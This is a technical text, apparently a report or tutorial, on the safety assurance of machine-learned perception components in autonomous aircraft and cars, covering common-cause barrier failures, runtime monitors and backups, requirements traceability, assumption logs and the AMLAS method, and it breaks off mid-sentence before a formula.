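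The industrial standard IEC 61508 assigns each safety function a safety integrity level, which sets a target based on the risk the function must control. Higher levels require more evidence. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, propose setting targets the same way for autonomous ships, but changing how developers show that an AI component meets its target, using a 2024 technical report, IEC TR 5469. The report classifies AI technology by how far existing standards can cover it. Learned perception typically falls into a class where those standards are not enough alone, but developers can identify additional methods to fill the gap.

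### When barriers fail together

Denney lists three assumptions that the risk calculation depends on: threats occur independently, barriers fail independently, and a threat always causes the top event if no barrier stops it. The third assumption is cautious, because some drifts would correct themselves. Assuming that barriers fail independently can make a system look much safer than it is.

In the invented example, with the recovery barrier improved to 0.98, if the second prevention barrier fails in half of the cases where the first does, the probability of an excursion is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02. This is 50 per million taxis, or fifty times the target. To meet the target through better emergency braking alone, the brake would have to fail no more than four times in 10,000 demands.

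| Case (invented numbers) | Excursions per million taxis | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independent barriers, recovery integrity 0.95 | 2.5 | 2.5 times |
| Independent barriers, recovery integrity 0.98 | 1 | Meets it |
| Recovery integrity 0.98, second barrier fails in half of the first barrier's failures | 50 | 50 times |

The second barrier could still have scored 0.99 in its own tests if engineers ran them in conditions where the first barrier works. Its integrity over all conditions would be lower, because it fails alongside the first barrier in 5% of demands. Measuring integrity accurately over all conditions would not remove the problem, though. If the second barrier fails in only 1% of demands, but the first barrier also fails each time, both fail together in 1% of demands, which is still ten times the target.

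Barriers are likely to fail together when a single cause can defeat them both. If a runtime monitor and a perception failover estimate the aircraft's position from the same camera as the network, dirt on the lens can make all three fail at once. Two networks with separate cameras can still share a weakness if they were trained on the same images, because both lack training on any conditions missing from those images. Networks of the same design may also make similar mistakes, since they discard the same details.

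The runway-alignment system could have all of these problems except the shared camera. Paul and colleagues used a network trained on morning, afternoon, overcast and night images together. Its squared error was still four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions, so three copies would all become less accurate at nightfall. All its images show one simulated runway, at Grant County International Airport. Before the network receives an image, software shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels, each the average of the 16 brightest points in its part of the picture. A bright reflection on a wet runway could survive this step better than a faded centreline, and would do so in all three units.

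One remedy is to calculate the risk separately for each set of conditions. *ReSonAte* (2021), a framework for assessing the risk of an autonomous system while it runs, makes each barrier's chance of success depend on the state of the system and its environment. Suppose low sun affects 10% of taxis, and two barriers each fail half the time in low sun and 1% of the time otherwise, independently of each other within each condition. Each barrier fails in 5.9% of taxis overall, so a calculation that assumes the barriers are independent overall predicts that both fail in about 0.35%. The true figure is about 2.5%, about seven times as high.

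Engineers can do this only for conditions they have thought of and measured. Denney, Pai and Johnson propose a Bayesian model that directly represents the relations between barriers, but it also needs information about how often barriers fail together. Good barriers rarely fail together in tests, so the most important number in the calculation often has the least data behind it. *Technology and Tool Development to Support Safety and Mission Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2017) therefore lists independence and common causes among the things to assure for the barriers as a group, in addition to whether each barrier works.

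### Mitigations for a learned component

An input filter, like the one in each runway-alignment unit, is the mitigation closest to the network. Engineers must decide how unfamiliar a runway image has to be before the filter blocks it, a question Paul and colleagues leave open. Fenn and colleagues note that many such filters are themselves learned, so they need the same kind of assurance as the network they protect. A filter also cannot help when the network gets an ordinary-looking image wrong.

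A monitor and a backup, both outside the network, deal with the network's wrong outputs. When the monitor detects signs of danger, a switch disconnects the network and hands control to the backup, a simpler function that engineers can check by conventional means. This arrangement, called runtime assurance, also includes a function that makes sure the monitor and backup receive trustworthy inputs. Aviation already uses it. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) gives the example of a system on military aircraft that warns the pilot of an imminent crash into the ground and takes control if the pilot does not respond.

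Fenn and colleagues consider the monitor and backup together because they protect against different failures. The monitor guards against misleading data, but if it can only mark an output as invalid, the aircraft is left with no data. The backup guards against loss of data, but if it starts only when the network signals a failure, it doesn't help when the network produces a wrong output without signalling one.

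The difficulty is building a good enough monitor, and each place to put it has a drawback. A monitor that receives only the network's inputs has to identify the images the network will misread, while one that receives only the outputs has to detect a wrong position without any view of the runway. A separate sensor can measure conditions that cause trouble, such as poor light, but only if engineers know what those conditions are. For the taxiing aircraft, a satellite positioning receiver could independently check the camera if it were accurate enough to distinguish a 2-metre offset from a safe one.

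In conventional aircraft software, adding a monitor and a backup can lower the design assurance level that a complex function needs. If the whole function needs level A, developers build the monitor and backup to level A and the complex function to level C. Fenn and colleagues set three conditions for doing the same with a learned function. Developers must assure the learned function to at least level C, the monitor must detect all of that function's failure conditions in all operating conditions, and no failure of the function may cause the monitor to fail. They think engineers could meet the third condition by keeping the function and monitor separate, but find it unclear whether engineers could meet the first two. Engineers can claim the reduction only once, so if they have used it for the whole system, they cannot use it again for a part.

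Dissimilar redundancy compares the results of several channels that do the same job in different ways. The channels may differ in their sensors, design or training data. Paul and colleagues chose three perception units because a single unit cannot detect that its answer to an unfamiliar but valid image is wrong. They require the flight management system to announce a failure when all three units disagree for 10 consecutive cycles, but they do not specify the length of a cycle. At one cycle per second, an aircraft rolling at 50 metres per second after landing would travel half a kilometre before the announcement. Replacing one camera unit with a different kind of sensor would probably reduce shared errors more than adding a fourth camera unit.

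Fenn and colleagues also examine a pattern from research on self-driving cars, in which the system replaces an uncertain estimate with a worst-case value. This works for a quantity such as tyre grip, where assuming too little makes the car more careful, but there is no safe value to substitute for the taxiing aircraft's sideways position. If the system wrongly assumes that the aircraft is too far left, it will steer right and may take the aircraft off the other side.

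### What NASA's guidance asks of the monitor and backup

Brat and Pai's preliminary recommendations are meant to inform regulators and industry standards. The monitor and backup should be simpler to specify and check than the function they protect. They should also be as independent of it as possible, and the conditions that make it fail must not disable them. A backup that steers the taxiing aircraft using the same camera would break this rule in fog. Emergency braking would satisfy it as long as neither the brake nor the signal that triggers it depends on the camera.

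The monitor should be developed as strictly as the worst outcome it is there to prevent requires, and never less strictly than the function it watches. It has to act early enough for the backup to work, and the backup has to be safe from any state in which it might take over. For the taxiing aircraft, these states include being on a wet runway at full taxi speed and already pointing towards the edge, so tests that start only from a dry runway and a small offset would not be enough.

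A network needs to be well designed even if a good monitor protects it. The industry standard ASTM F3269-21 supports using runtime assurance around functions that have not gone through the traditional development process, but warns against using it to make up for bad design. Brat and Pai keep every assurance obligation on the protected function. They argue that engineers must show the combined system is safe, and that assuring the network provides another layer of defence if the parts interact in harmful ways. The risk calculation also supports assuring the network, because if the network fails twice as often, the demands on the monitor double, and so does the risk on that path, even if the monitor is equally reliable.

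### When a mitigation creates another hazard

Brat and Pai also require engineers to analyse how the monitor itself could cause harm, and to feed the results back into the safety analysis of the whole system. For example, the input filter in the runway-alignment system turns misleading data into missing data. Both are catastrophic when they affect all three units, so a stricter filter is not necessarily safer.

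Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lenient filter allows misleading data on 10 landings in a million and causes a loss of data on 5. A stricter filter might reduce misleading data to 2 landings but increase loss of data to 40. Misleading data would be five times rarer, but the number of landings with a catastrophic failure condition would rise from 15 to 42. An engineer who looked only at the path for misleading data would record the change as an improvement.

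Redundancy helps with lost data only if the three filters do not all reject their images at once. If maintenance staff update all three cameras on the same day, all three units may stop producing estimates on the next landing. Updating one camera at a time and checking its output before updating the next would be a simple mitigation. It belongs in the policy as a procedure with someone responsible for it.

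A single bow-tie diagram can easily miss the side effects of a barrier. *ReSonAte* notes that these diagrams describe linear sequences of events and cannot represent more complex interactions. In a safety architecture, engineers can add a barrier's side effect as a threat in another diagram. For example, emergency braking is a recovery barrier for runway excursions, but an unnecessary stop is a threat in the diagram for collisions on the runway.

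The same target can then limit both. If the brake comes on without cause in one taxi in a thousand, it leaves an aircraft stopped on the runway 1,000 times per million taxis. To keep the resulting collisions to one per million taxis, at most one in a thousand of those stops can end in a collision. Meeting that limit depends on barriers outside the aircraft, such as air traffic controllers who can tell a landing aircraft to go around. Brat and Pai accept that a more safety-critical monitor may give more false alarms, but the number the policy can allow depends on what happens after each one.

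## How are assumptions and links to functions and components recorded?

After choosing a mitigation, engineers write requirements for it and allocate each one to the function or component that must meet it. They also record the hazard each requirement mitigates, the higher-level requirement it comes from and the assumptions it depends on.

### From heading angle to training data

Paul and colleagues give four example requirements for the runway-alignment system. In their tables, only the training-data requirement has entries for "Mitigates Hazard" and "Allocated To". The other allocations below come from a machine-readable version in an appendix.

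| Subject | Requirement | Mitigates hazard | Allocated to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception unit (system level) | Compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's during approach and landing | None given | Perception unit |
| Neural network (high level) | Compute the same angle on receiving a filtered image | None given | Perception unit |
| Training data (low level) | Include augmentation for all known non-adversarial variations that can affect the network's output in the foreseeable operating conditions | Hazardously misleading correction data | Neural network |
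| Flight management system (downstream) | Announce a failure to determine lateral position when the data from all three units disagree for 10 consecutive cycles | None given | Flight management system |

Augmentation means making extra training images by altering existing ones, for instance by tilting them or adding noise. "Non-adversarial" excludes changes that an attacker designs to fool the network.

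The network requirement follows from the system requirement because the unit can supply the angle only if its network computes it. The training-data requirement has no parent requirement. Paul and colleagues wrote it to prevent robustness failure, a hazard in which noise or distortion causes the network to make errors. The software standard DO-178C uses the term "derived requirement" for one that does not trace directly to a higher-level requirement. The link to the hazard is then the main record of why the requirement exists, and without it a later engineer might delete the requirement as unnecessary.

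The requirement on the flight management system is there to catch some of the errors that better training does not prevent.

### Auditing the requirements

Paul and colleagues offer these requirements as illustrations and treat the quality of the training-data requirement as out of scope. The gaps are still worth finding because a reviewer would have to look for the same ones in a real policy.

The most serious omission is that the system requirement covers heading angle but not cross-track position, although the network estimates both. An aircraft rolling parallel to the centreline, 10 metres to one side, has a heading error of zero. A perception unit could report that correctly and fully meet its requirement without giving any information about the offset. The flight management system has to announce when it cannot determine lateral position, but no requirement makes the perception units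 supply that position.

The system requirement also sets no limit on error or delay, so a unit that gives an angle 20 degrees out, or five seconds late, still computes an angle as required. The requirement covers approach as well as landing. The hazard assessment defines approach as ending when the landing flare begins, while the aircraft is still in the air, but the training images show an aircraft moving along a runway, and the failure conditions all concern landing. Engineers would need either to remove approach from the requirement or to collect images and assess hazards for it.

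The training-data requirement is wrongly assigned to the network, which does not control the images it is trained on. The entry should instead list the dataset and the team that builds it. The "all known" variations condition is also weak, because a team that knew only about tilt and noise could meet it without including any images with glare. The hazard field lists misleading data from the three units combined, while the text's explanation gives the hazard as the robustness failure inside one network. Both may be right, since the robustness failure can lead to misleading data, but the record should include that step.

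The disagreement check misses any error that all three units share. On the plainest reading, it also does nothing when two units agree on a wrong value and the third is right, because all three have to disagree. The requirement gives no tolerance, and three estimates with several decimal places will almost never match exactly, so a literal implementation would announce a failure on nearly every landing. Nine cycles of disagreement followed by one of agreement would restart the count. The requirement also does not specify what happens after the announcement. In the version of the system without a human, the flight management system would have to switch to another source of position or take some other action itself.

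A better system requirement might be that, during the landing roll and in stated conditions, each unit estimates position to within 1 metre and heading to within 1 degree, and delivers both within a tenth of a second. These numbers are invented, and real ones would have to come from an analysis of how much error and delay the steering can tolerate.

### What the requirements take for granted

Meeting a requirement keeps the aircraft safe only if certain assumptions hold. The NASA presentation *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (Neogi, 2024) divides the work into checking the learned component, checking the assumptions, and checking that the two together produce the required safety property. For example, if a network is accurate to within 1 metre in daylight and the operator flies only in daylight, engineers still have to show that the aircraft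 stays on the runway when its position estimate is 1 metre out.

Some assumptions are about the environment, such as that runway markings will be visible. Neogi wants engineers to validate these during design and in operation, because they are often physical conditions outside the designers' control.

Other assumptions concern how images are processed before they reach the network. In the runway-alignment system, the camera units prepare each image before the perception units receive it. For the example network, this included cropping out the sky and the aircraft's nose and shifting the image's brightness to a fixed average. Paul and colleagues assume that images are prepared identically in development, certification tests and service, since otherwise the test results may no longer hold. This may not be enough, because the example network was trained only on images from the right-wing camera,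 and the cameras on the left wing and nose film the runway from different positions. The policy would also need to assume that each network was trained on images like those from its own camera.

The perception unit's safety depends on how the downstream flight management system responds to bad data, and may also depend on a human supervisor if there is one. If a component needs a person to act in a certain way to meet its criteria, Neogi treats that behaviour as an assumption to validate. For example, a pilot may have to notice an alert and take over within a few seconds. The version of the runway-alignment system without a human doesn't need this assumption, but it also has one less mitigation.

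Independence assumptions are easy to leave unstated because they describe how components relate, so no single component's specification contains them. For example, a risk calculation may assume that the three perception units seldom err together. If only the calculation's spreadsheet records this assumption, engineers who later decide to train all three networks on one dataset may never see it.

### What a usable entry contains

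A usable entry states the assumption precisely enough to test and lists the claims that depend on it. "The markings are visible", for example, is too vague. The entry also includes an owner, a way to validate the assumption and a sign that it has failed. The entries below are invented for the runway-alignment system.

| Assumption | Dependent claim | Owner | Validation | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
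| Environment: at least 80% of the centreline paint is visible | Position estimates are within 1 metre | Airport operator | Runway inspections; tests with worn markings | An inspection finds less paint |
| Upstream: camera software prepares images as it did for the training set | Test accuracy carries over to service | Camera supplier | Run stored images through both versions | Outputs differ after an update |
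| Downstream: the flight management system changes to a backup within 1 second of announcing a failure | Disagreement between units does not cause incorrect steering | Flight management system supplier | Tests with deliberately false data | A logged change takes longer |
| Human supervision: the pilot takes over within 4 seconds of an alert | Loss of data does not cause an excursion | Airline | Simulator trials with working pilots | Slower takeovers in training |
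| Independence: at most 1 in 100 large errors in one unit coincides with a similar error in another | Comparing units catches most wrong estimates | Aircraft manufacturer | Test all three units on the same landings, including at night and in low sun | Shared errors exceed this rate |

The owner has to know about the assumption and accept it. An airport operator who doesn't know about the 80% figure will repaint the runway on the usual schedule, even if the figure is in the policy. The list of dependent claims matters most when an assumption fails, because engineers can use it to see which parts of the safety argument they can no longer rely on. Denney and Pai link safety indicators directly to assumptions, so that measurements in service can reveal when an assumption fails.

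Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) derive measurable environmental assumptions from hazards in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. Using the example of a self-parking car, they trace a hazard, such as failing to detect an object, through a fault tree to conditions such as fog, poor light or a wet road. They then give each condition a unit and limits. For instance, their worst grade of fog is visibility below 60 metres, and twilight runs from 0.0011 to 10.8 lux. The car can compare its own measurements with these limits while it drives.

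They also use a decision tree, a learned set of if-then rules, to refine the limits from simulation results. Taken literally, two of the printed rules conflict. With the same limits on lighting, fog and sun angle, one rule puts every speed above about 44 km/h outside the safe conditions, while another puts speeds above about 57 km/h inside them if rainfall is no more than 1.84 centimetres an hour. A car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain satisfies both rules. Software can find such contradictions because the conditions are numbers, but it couldn't if they were recorded as "moderate speed" and "acceptable weather".

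### When one supplier depends on another

The owners in the table work for different organisations, and none of them can validate the whole set. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, propose that each supplier write an assurance case for its own component. In it, the supplier guarantees certain properties if the component's inputs meet certain demands. The manufacturer then builds the system's case by matching each demand with a guarantee from another supplier.

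One example is a component that detects whether a worker is in a given area. Its supplier might guarantee correct information as long as the camera feeding it is free of particular faults, and the camera supplier's case would then have to guarantee that those faults are absent. If the camera is infrared, the component also relies on the worker being warm enough to detect through clothing. No other component can guarantee that, so the assumption becomes a restriction on use, here on what workers may wear.

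Matching also shows where a learned component cannot meet a demand. Adler and Klaes put the error rate for common classification tasks between one in ten and one in a thousand, even when developers take many of the usual precautions. A manufacturer whose design allows one error in 10,000 uses would see that such a component makes too many errors, and would have to add protection or change the design.

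Paul and colleagues divide the runway-alignment system in a similar way. To complete their argument for a perception unit, engineers must show that adequate requirements exist for the flight management system. The flight management system's own certification covers whether it meets them. This lets each team work on what it understands, but their wording has to match exactly. If the perception supplier's argument counts estimates more than 1 metre apart as disagreeing, but the flight management supplier sets the threshold at 5 metres, each could have a sound case for its own component. The aircraft would still ignore a 3-metre disagreement that the perception supplier expected it to detect. It makes sense for the manufacturer to be responsible for these matches, because only the manufacturer sees both cases.

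Adler and Klaes also describe a package for exchanging this information, the Digital Dependability Identity. Its core is an assurance case in a formal notation, linked to the hazard analysis, the system architecture and models of how errors spread between components. A manufacturer can use it to check how a supplier arrived at an assumption, for example through a fault tree, instead of receiving only the final list of assumptions.

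### The linked logs in AdvoCATE

A policy with hundreds of such links is hard to maintain by hand. Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025) find in *OntoGSN* that assurance cases are still difficult to manage, although tools help people build them.

*Ontology-integrated Model-based Assurance Cases* (2020) shows how NASA's AdvoCATE links its logs, using the example of an autonomous underwater vehicle that surveys the seabed and objects such as mines. A learned controller is part of the planner that chooses the vehicle's path. One hazard log entry is that the planner outputs the wrong heading, which could cause a collision. The entry lists monitoring and failover as mitigations and links to their requirements. The requirements log records how engineers will verify each requirement and which functions and components must meet it. The components come from a tree of the vehicle's physical parts.

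The evidence log records where each item came from and what conclusion it supports. Denney shows an entry for data on the vehicle's state in operation, with a version number, a list of the other evidence it depends on and the status "pending". A reviewer can see when a claim depends on evidence that does not exist yet. The log also separates evidence from the design stage from evidence collected while the system runs.

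"Allocation" has two meanings in AdvoCATE. A requirement is allocated to the component responsible for meeting it, but a hazard is allocated to the place where it is located. One example query uses both meanings to find requirements allocated to the planner that mitigate hazards allocated to the vehicle's fins. If a fin sticks open, the planner may have to compensate by steering differently. A policy should record the hazard's location and the responsible component in separate fields, or a reader may assume the broken part is responsible for dealing with the failure.

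AdvoCATE can also generate parts of the safety argument by filling in a template from the logs. If an engineer adds an assumption to the generated argument, the tool keeps it when it regenerates the argument. The engineer can copy the assumption back to the template, so that arguments about other hazards include a place for it.

### SADL, RACK and a query for missing mitigations

GE puts the records in a database that any team can search. The database, RACK (Rapid Assurance Curation Kit), came from a programme to speed up software certification run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Engineers define its contents in SADL (Semantic Application Design Language), which resembles simple English but is strict enough for a computer to process. For example, the SADL entry for the training-data requirement contains the line "with architectureAllocation RPS-ANN", where RPS-ANN is the network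 in the runway perception subsystem.

*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) describes the links available for each requirement. "Governs" points to the item the requirement is about, "satisfies" to its parent requirement and "mitigates" to a hazard. The GE team added fields for allocation and for the reason behind the requirement. They tested the links on a backup power supply for flight recorders, using one query to trace software requirements to system requirements and another to trace requirements to hazards.

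Other teams have extended the database. *DesCert* (2022) describes a project that uses seven relations to record where evidence came from, including which activity generated an item, which earlier item it came from and who was responsible. A reviewer who doubts a test result can use these relations to find the test run that produced it and the person or tool responsible.

A policy reviewer might begin by looking for hazards that no allocated requirement mitigates. In a simplified form of SPARQL, a standard query language for linked data, the query is:

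```
SELECT ?hazard WHERE {
  ?hazard a HAZARD .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?requirement mitigates ?hazard .
    ?requirement architectureAllocation ?component .
  }
}
```

The query lists every hazard that no allocated requirement mitigates. On the SADL encoding of the runway-alignment system, it would return all six failure conditions, because the encoding contains allocations but no "mitigates" links. That result reflects missing data more than gaps in the design.

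An engineer could add the links that Paul and colleagues describe in their text and tables. The training-data requirement would then mitigate the robustness failure and the misleading data, and the disagreement check would mitigate the misleading data and the incorrect steering. The query would return three failure conditions: unfamiliar input, loss of data from all three units and loss of steering. These form the chain from rejected images to lost steering. They reveal a real gap in the example, because no requirement limits how many good images a filter may reject or specifies what the flight management system should do without data.

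### What automated checks can miss

Software can check that a link exists and that both ends are the right type of record. This check catches more mistakes when the database defines each type narrowly. In the GE model, "mitigates" can point to any entity, a category that includes files and tests as well as hazards. The allocation field accepts anything, so a requirement allocated to a phase of flight would pass the check. Restricting allocations to functions, components and named teams would catch more mistakes with little extra work.

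The runway-alignment encoding contains several kinds of error. The input filter and the neural network have the same identifier, so a database that looks up records by identifier could merge them, making the filter appear to be part of the component it protects. A simple search for duplicates would find this error. The network requirement is allocated to the whole perception unit, although its text names the network. A type check would accept this allocation because the perception unit is a valid component, so a person would have to read the requirement to notice the error.

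The printed tables also differ from the encoding in giving no severity for the two network failures, both of which the encoding classes as catastrophic, with design assurance level A. Software could report the difference, but engineers would have to decide which version is right.

A link can also be false even when it has the right type. Once an engineer links the disagreement check to incorrect steering, the query counts that hazard as covered, even though the check misses shared errors. The GE model has fields for recording whether a requirement is correct and complete, with space for comments if it is not, but a reviewer still has to make those judgments. An engineer who is unsure which hazard a requirement mitigates should leave the field blank, because a query can find blank fields but can't detect a plausible wrong answer.

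## What evidence shows that a learned component meets its safety requirements?

Once a policy allocates a requirement to a neural network, engineers need evidence that the network meets it. A good test score is such evidence only if the requirement captures the hazard, the test images resemble those the network will process in service, and the vehicle runs the same network that engineers tested. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, covers all three conditions. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) updated it. AMLAS mainly addresses networks trained on labelled examples before they enter service. *Assuring the Safety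 of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to components that learn by trial and error.

### The six stages of AMLAS

| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements allocated to the component | The component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment |
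| 2. Machine-learning requirements | Allocated requirements; system and environment descriptions | Performance and robustness requirements; results of validating them | These requirements validly express the allocated ones |
| 3. Data | Machine-learning requirements | Data requirements; separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
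| 4. Model learning | Machine-learning requirements; development and internal test data | The chosen model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | The model; its requirements; verification data | Test results and any formal proofs | The model satisfies each requirement on data its developers did not use |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model; system and environment descriptions; platform specification | Log of deployment assumptions; platform check; integration test results | The allocated requirements still hold once the component is in the system |

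The scoping claim is the top-level claim of the argument, and the other stages support it. At each stage, engineers fill in a template in Goal Structuring Notation with the documents they have produced. They also return to earlier stages when necessary. For example, if verification shows that the network fails in fog, they may have to change the robustness requirement, collect more foggy images and train again.

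The 2021 guidance had a single activity for integrating the model into the system. The 2025 version replaces it with two. Engineers first record their assumptions about the deployed system, then check that the real hardware and software match them.

### From a missed stop sign to a measurable requirement

Paterson and colleagues use the example of an object detector that must find stop signs in a self-driving car's camera images. The hazard is that the car misses a sign and drives into a junction. Engineers first decide how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, for example by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver. They then divide that number by the number of stop signs on a typical 1,000 miles of road to get the permitted chance of missing any one sign.

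The camera films each sign in many frames, so the required detection rate per frame depends on the frame rate and on how the car's decision software combines frames. The required distance depends on the car's top speed and its worst braking on a poor road. Paterson and colleagues don't work through these calculations with real data, but they give three illustrative requirements as the result:

- The detector finds any stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
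- The probability of reporting a stop sign that does not exist is below 1% in each frame.
- The detector places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The limit on false detections exists because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. The limit also depends heavily on the decision software. At 30 frames per second, a false detection in 1% of frames would occur about every three seconds, so the software must wait for the same detection in several frames before it brakes.

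Other parts of the system can change these numbers. Hawkins and colleagues note that a backup without machine learning may reduce what the learned component has to achieve, and that human oversight may do the same if engineers account for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

In the second stage, engineers turn the three requirements into something they can measure on a network. Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, a common score for object detectors. It combines the share of reported signs that are real, the share of real signs that the network finds, and how well the predicted box around each sign overlaps the true one. The performance requirement is a score of at least 0.90 for stop signs, and the robustness requirement is that the score doesn't fall below this across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

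A single score makes networks easy to compare, but it can hide a violation of the original requirements. Suppose a detector finds the sign in 90% of frames with no false alarms, and misses it in the other 10% at every sensitivity setting. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes, but it misses the sign in twice as many frames as the 95% requirement allows.

Paterson and colleagues accept that engineers must justify the 0.90 threshold against all three requirements. For position, they propose showing that a box overlap poor enough to break the precision requirement would also break the 1.2-metre limit. To support the safety argument, engineers would need to show the reverse, that any position error above 1.2 metres would cause the detector to fail on precision. Otherwise, a detector could pass while misplacing signs by more than 1.2 metres. It would be safer to keep the three original requirements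 as separate tests and use mean average precision only to compare candidates.

The 2021 guidance has a similar difficulty with its example of a pedestrian detector. The system-level requirement is to identify pedestrians at or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. For the network, this becomes a requirement that any box it draws around a pedestrian be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A network that missed a pedestrian would draw no box and so would not break this requirement, which means engineers would need another one to cover missed pedestrians.

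### Why average accuracy is a poor substitute

Average accuracy measures errors per image, but harm usually depends on consecutive errors at a critical moment. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives requirements for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a "no entry" sign. Losing the warning is a minor failure condition because pilots also look out for the signs, so it may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours. The safety analysis allows the learned component to cause a missed sign on 4 in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 for each sign because a four-hour flight involves two signs on average.

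The system needs to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. At the maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to find the sign. The component examines 12 images and confirms the sign if enough of them contain a detection.

Suppose a system must detect a sign in at least six of 12 images to confirm it, and the limit on failures to confirm is 2 signs in 10,000. If misses are independent from one image to the next, a network can miss about 12% of images and still meet the limit. If another network misses only 0.1% of images, but always because glare hides the same sign in all 12, it fails to confirm one sign in 1,000, which is five times the limit.

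An average also counts missing a stop sign and reporting one that isn't there as equal mistakes, although they lead to different accidents. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that if records from real driving likewise don't separate false alarms from misses, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to use them cautiously.

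### Data, verification and deployment

A network learns its behaviour from images, so the dataset defines much of what a detailed specification would otherwise define. Paterson and colleagues require the dataset to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the stop-sign detector, relevance means that images must resemble those from the car's camera and show signs found on UK roads. The example dataset comes from Germany, so engineers must remove signs that the UK doesn't use. Accuracy includes drawing each box around the whole sign, even when something hides part of it. Balance means having equal numbers of each type of sign.

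Completeness is harder because the data must include every viable combination of the conditions in the robustness requirement. With four grades each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, there are 1,728 combinations. Ten images of each would take over 17,000 images for a single type of sign, though some combinations are impossible. In the example, the dataset has too few images of heavy rain, so engineers add synthetic ones. The argument then also depends on how closely synthetic rain resembles real rain.

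Developers use internal test data to choose between candidate networks, so the chosen network may have scored well partly by luck on those images. AMLAS therefore requires an independent verification set that developers have not used. This set should concentrate on difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. It need not be balanced or complete.

Engineers can also look for the point where the detector fails. In an illustrative plot, the score falls below 0.90 once the simulated fog exceeds level 0.5. If normal operation never involves thicker fog, the engineers can argue that the detector is robust enough. To use this limit in a policy, they would have to convert 0.5 into something the car can measure, such as visibility in metres. Formal methods can prove that no fog below a certain level changes the classification of a given image, but the proof covers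 only the images that engineers check, and the methods don't yet scale to many networks that industry uses.

The network in the car may also differ from the one that passed verification. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's parameters less precisely, so engineers repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and relying on manual work with little support from software tools. The 2025 version of AMLAS does require monitoring in service, but Paterson and colleagues leave open how to keep the verification evidence valid throughout a system's life.

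### What the runway network's results say about data coverage

The runway-alignment example shows why including a condition in the training data doesn't establish that a network works in that condition. Paul and colleagues report results for five networks of the same design, each trained on different simulated images. The table gives the test loss, which combines the squared errors in position and heading, so lower is better.

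| Training images | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The afternoon network has a loss of 68.9 at night, and training on all four conditions cuts this to 15.7. A likely cause of the remaining gap between night and day is that night images contain too little information, especially after the software has shrunk them to 8 by 16 pixels. A shortage of night images cannot explain the gap, because each condition supplied about 45,000 training images, and even the network trained only on night images has a loss of 21.6 at night.

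An average would hide much of the difference between day and night. The network trained on all conditions has a mean loss of about 6.4 over the whole test set, which is typical of neither day nor night landings. If only 5% of landings took place at night, the mean would be about 3.9, almost as low as in daylight alone.

Engineers cannot tell from the loss whether the network is safe, even by day, because the loss combines errors in distance and angle. A loss of 15.7 could come mostly from a sideways error of about 4 metres or mostly from a heading error. To test a requirement derived from a hazard, engineers would have to report the two errors separately, along with how often each exceeds its limit.

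Given the night results, a policy could restrict operation to daylight. The tests include no dusk or dawn images, so the restriction would need to set a minimum measured light level, with some margin. It would also make the system much less useful if it is a backup for incapacitated pilots, who may need it at any hour.

The policy could instead require new data. Another 45,000 similar images would probably help little, so larger images, a more sensitive camera or a wider range of runway lighting would make more sense. Engineers would then have to repeat the tests for every condition, since gains at night may reduce accuracy by day. In overcast conditions, the network trained on all the images already has more than twice the loss of the one trained only on overcast images.

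The remaining option is to add a mitigation, but the existing input filter is unlikely to be enough. A filter built for the afternoon network might reject night images, but the better network was trained on some, so its filter would probably let them through. A separate position sensor for use at night would address the weakness more directly.

### Estimating a failure rate

Test results for each condition are more useful when engineers also know the operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input in service. Suppose a network misclassifies 0.1% of images by day and 4% at dusk. If 5% of its images are taken at dusk, its overall failure rate is about 0.3%. If 20% are, the same network's failure rate is about 0.9%.

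Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply this idea to very small regions of the input space, which they call cells. For a classifier, the probability of misclassifying the next input is:

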